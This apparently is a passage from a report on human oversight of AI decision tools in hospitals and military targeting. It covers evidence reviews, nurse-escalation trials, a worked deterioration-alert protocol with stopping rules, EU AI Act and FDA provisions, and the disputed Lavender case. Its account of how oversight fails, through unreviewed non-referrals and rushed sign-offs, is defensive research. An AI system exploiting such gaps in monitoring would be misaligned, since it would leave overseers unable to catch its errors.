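| Compare people alone with people using AI | 86 |
| Discuss patient safety risks | 31 |
| Discuss accountability | 27 |
| Propose ways to contest or override the AI | 11 |
| Propose records of how the AI influenced decisions | 6 |
| Propose monitoring after deployment | 6 |

The small numbers in the last three rows count proposals for a safeguard, whether or not anyone tested it. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions measured how patients fared in real care.

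Thirteen of the papers held that the clinician remains responsible. Strong and colleagues warn that this position can become a legal default that does nothing to prevent predictable failures. For example, software can influence which patients a doctor looks at first, but the doctor remains liable for those she reaches too late.

Part of the gap is understandable because 88 of the 140 studies concerned diagnosis, often with clinicians reading past cases in controlled conditions where no hospital policy applied. Such studies can't test whether a night nurse can get an alert switched off, for example, so a hospital can't cite them as evidence that its oversight works.

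The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* covers 28 reports and found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI error. Nurses or doctors kept the authority to decide in all four of the reports that evaluated workflows with real patients, but two of these four show why that authority alone is not enough.

In a trial with 2,164 analysed participants, patients at an outpatient reception spoke to a chatbot, which called in a nurse when it detected an uncertain answer. It flagged 34 of 40 responses that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful, so no flag prompted a nurse to step in for the other six. When software decides which cases a person sees, the evaluator has to examine a sample of the cases it didn't refer.

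The other workflow was a telephone system that prepared patients for medical procedures. A registered nurse had to review and sign off every call, which is much more thorough but takes time. The researchers estimated that nurses spent 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with 20 minutes under usual care. They calculated the first figure from the times at which nurses signed reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more, and based the second on nurses' own estimates. The study therefore can't show how much work the oversight saved or created. A hospital that underestimates this work will give staff too little time to do it.

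### From silent running to an assurance case

Institutions need several methods to answer all the questions in this section, starting with those that put patients at the least risk. Silent running, suggested earlier for a sepsis model, tests accuracy on local patients but can't test oversight, because staff never see the alerts.

The next step is early live evaluation, in which a few wards use the system while researchers watch closely for confusion, delays and workarounds. The DECIDE-AI guideline sets out what reports of such studies should cover, including safety, human factors, how users interact with the system and the setting in which they use it. It is a guideline for reporting, so a study can follow it and still find the system unsafe.

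A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether patients benefit. For a ward alert, randomising whole wards usually makes more sense than randomising individual patients, because a nurse who gets alerts for some of her patients may become more watchful with the others, which would hide part of the effect.

Monitoring after deployment can detect changes that a trial couldn't have covered, such as a new type of patient, a software update or staff who have stopped reading the alerts. In an incident review, reviewers reconstruct what the software displayed, what staff knew and how long they had, then ask which earlier decisions made the error likely. In the Detroit case, such a review would have covered the choice of system as well as the officers' investigation. Incident reports are a biased sample because people report the errors they notice, so a hospital should also review some randomly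 chosen cases in which nobody complained.

An assurance case brings the results together. It is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place, with evidence for each step. For a ward alert, the main claim might be that using it on six named wards does not increase the risk to patients. This claim would rest on narrower ones:

- Enough alerts are right and early, according to the silent run.
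- Nurses recover from wrong alerts, according to simulations with planted errors.
- Answering alerts does not delay care for other patients, according to ward timings.
- Someone can stop the system at any hour, according to drills.

Each claim should be accompanied by the conditions that would make it invalid. For instance, the second claim might stop being true if the developer changes the display, and the third if the hospital cuts night staffing. Without these conditions, an assurance case can stay on file long after its evidence is out of date.

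One objection is that people who want to use a system will write a persuasive document about it. A hospital can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to challenge the argument. A standard form may also help, such as Gaube and colleagues' template for recording who oversees a system, with what authority, which signals they receive and how they may intervene. They tried it in four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In a hiring example, filling it in revealed that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other. Nobody has yet shown that using the template reduces harm.

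### A protocol for a deterioration alert

Suppose a hospital with 20 similar wards and 20,000 patient stays a year wants to introduce an alert for patients who are getting worse. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real hospital would set its own before seeing any results.

| Stage | Question | Measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running, three months | Would alerts have been right and early? | Alerts per early, correct warning | There are more than 10 alerts per early warning |
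| Simulation, 20 nurses | Do nurses recover from wrong alerts? | Decisions with misleading alerts and with no alert | Nurses do at least 10 points worse with misleading alerts |
| Early live use, two wards, six weeks | Can staff use it safely at work? | Time from alert to bedside; overrides; delays for other patients | Reviewers attribute a serious harm to the alert, or other urgent calls wait five minutes longer |
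| Randomised trial, several hospitals | Do patients do better? | Deaths and cardiac arrests | An independent committee finds harm, or concludes that a benefit has become very unlikely |
| Routine use | Does it still work? | Share of alerts that are right; response times; drills | Fewer than 25 of 150 monthly alerts are right for two months, and reviewers find no harmless explanation |

In the silent run, 150 of 5,000 patients deteriorate. The software raises an alert for 450 patients, and 105 of these alerts are right, but in 45 of those cases staff had called for help before the alert. That leaves 60 early warnings, or one for every 7.5 alerts, so the system passes. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, the hospital would spend 75 minutes of nursing time per early warning. It has to decide whether that time would do more good on extra rounds.

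The simulation is a small version of the Joint Activity Testing described in the previous section. If nurses fail the simulation, the hospital can change the display and test again before any patient is at risk.

Early live use can reveal frequent problems, such as an alert that always arrives during handover, but it can't establish that the system is safe. Two wards would see only about 22 alerts in six weeks. Even if none of them caused harm, the true rate of harmful alerts could be as high as 13 percent.

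The trial has to be much larger. Suppose 2 percent of patients die or have a cardiac arrest, and the alert might reduce this to 1.8 percent. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d, where p is the average rate. This gives about 75,000 stays per group, or more than seven years of this hospital's patients, and randomising by ward would increase the number further. The hospital should therefore join a trial with other hospitals. If it can't, it could measure something more frequent, such as the time until a patient gets treatment, though this would be weaker evidence of benefit.

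In routine use, the hospital expects about 35 of 150 monthly alerts to be right. The number would fall below 25 by chance alone in about one month in 50, so two such months in a row are a good reason to investigate, though not proof of a fault. As with the heart attack predictions discussed earlier, an alert can look wrong because staff responded to it and prevented the deterioration. Reviewers should therefore judge a sample of alerts by the patient's condition when the alert appeared.

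The hospital should also name a person and a deputy for every shift to apply the stopping rules. Neither should report to the manager who bought the software. If the developer replaces the model, the new version goes back to silent running.

### European law

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to July 2026) requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

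Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals and dispatch centres that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

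These provisions cover most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, but they don't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. A hospital could train its staff, give them authority and install a stop button, and still not know whether they notice wrong advice. The six-month minimum may also be too short for redress, since a patient may not complain until after that.

These duties do not apply yet. Most of them were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's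 *Article 26*.

The earlier date applies to systems listed in Annex III, whose essential services category includes software that prioritises emergency calls, dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. A ward alert that qualifies as a high-risk medical device would therefore have until August 2028. Article 26 requires users of Annex III systems to tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them, but that requirement doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

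### American rules for medicine and war

In the US, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA doubts that they have time to do this in an emergency, so software that alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating is likely to count as a device. A hospital would still have to find out whether its own nurses have enough time and authority to question the alert, because the classification only determines whether the FDA oversees the product.

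The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the US, the January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and operator training. It doesn't define "appropriate" by a minimum review time or a required rate of error detection, and it may not cover software that only suggests targets to planning staff.

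A disputed case from the war in Gaza shows why review time matters. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers in the early weeks of the war often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

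The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The existence of such a database and the stated policy of independent review are therefore established. The 20-second figure, the error rate and the description of what officers checked are allegations, and no public log confirms or refutes them.

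A short review can be adequate, because other analysts may already have spent hours on the same file, but the last check must be able to detect the errors that are likely at that point. If the allegation is true, this check mostly could not, because confirming that someone is a man does not show whether he is a militant. An investigator with access to the records could test the allegation by examining when officers opened and approved each file, what they looked at, and how many recommendations they rejected. A military could also insert files with known errors during training and count how many its officers catch in the time they normally have.
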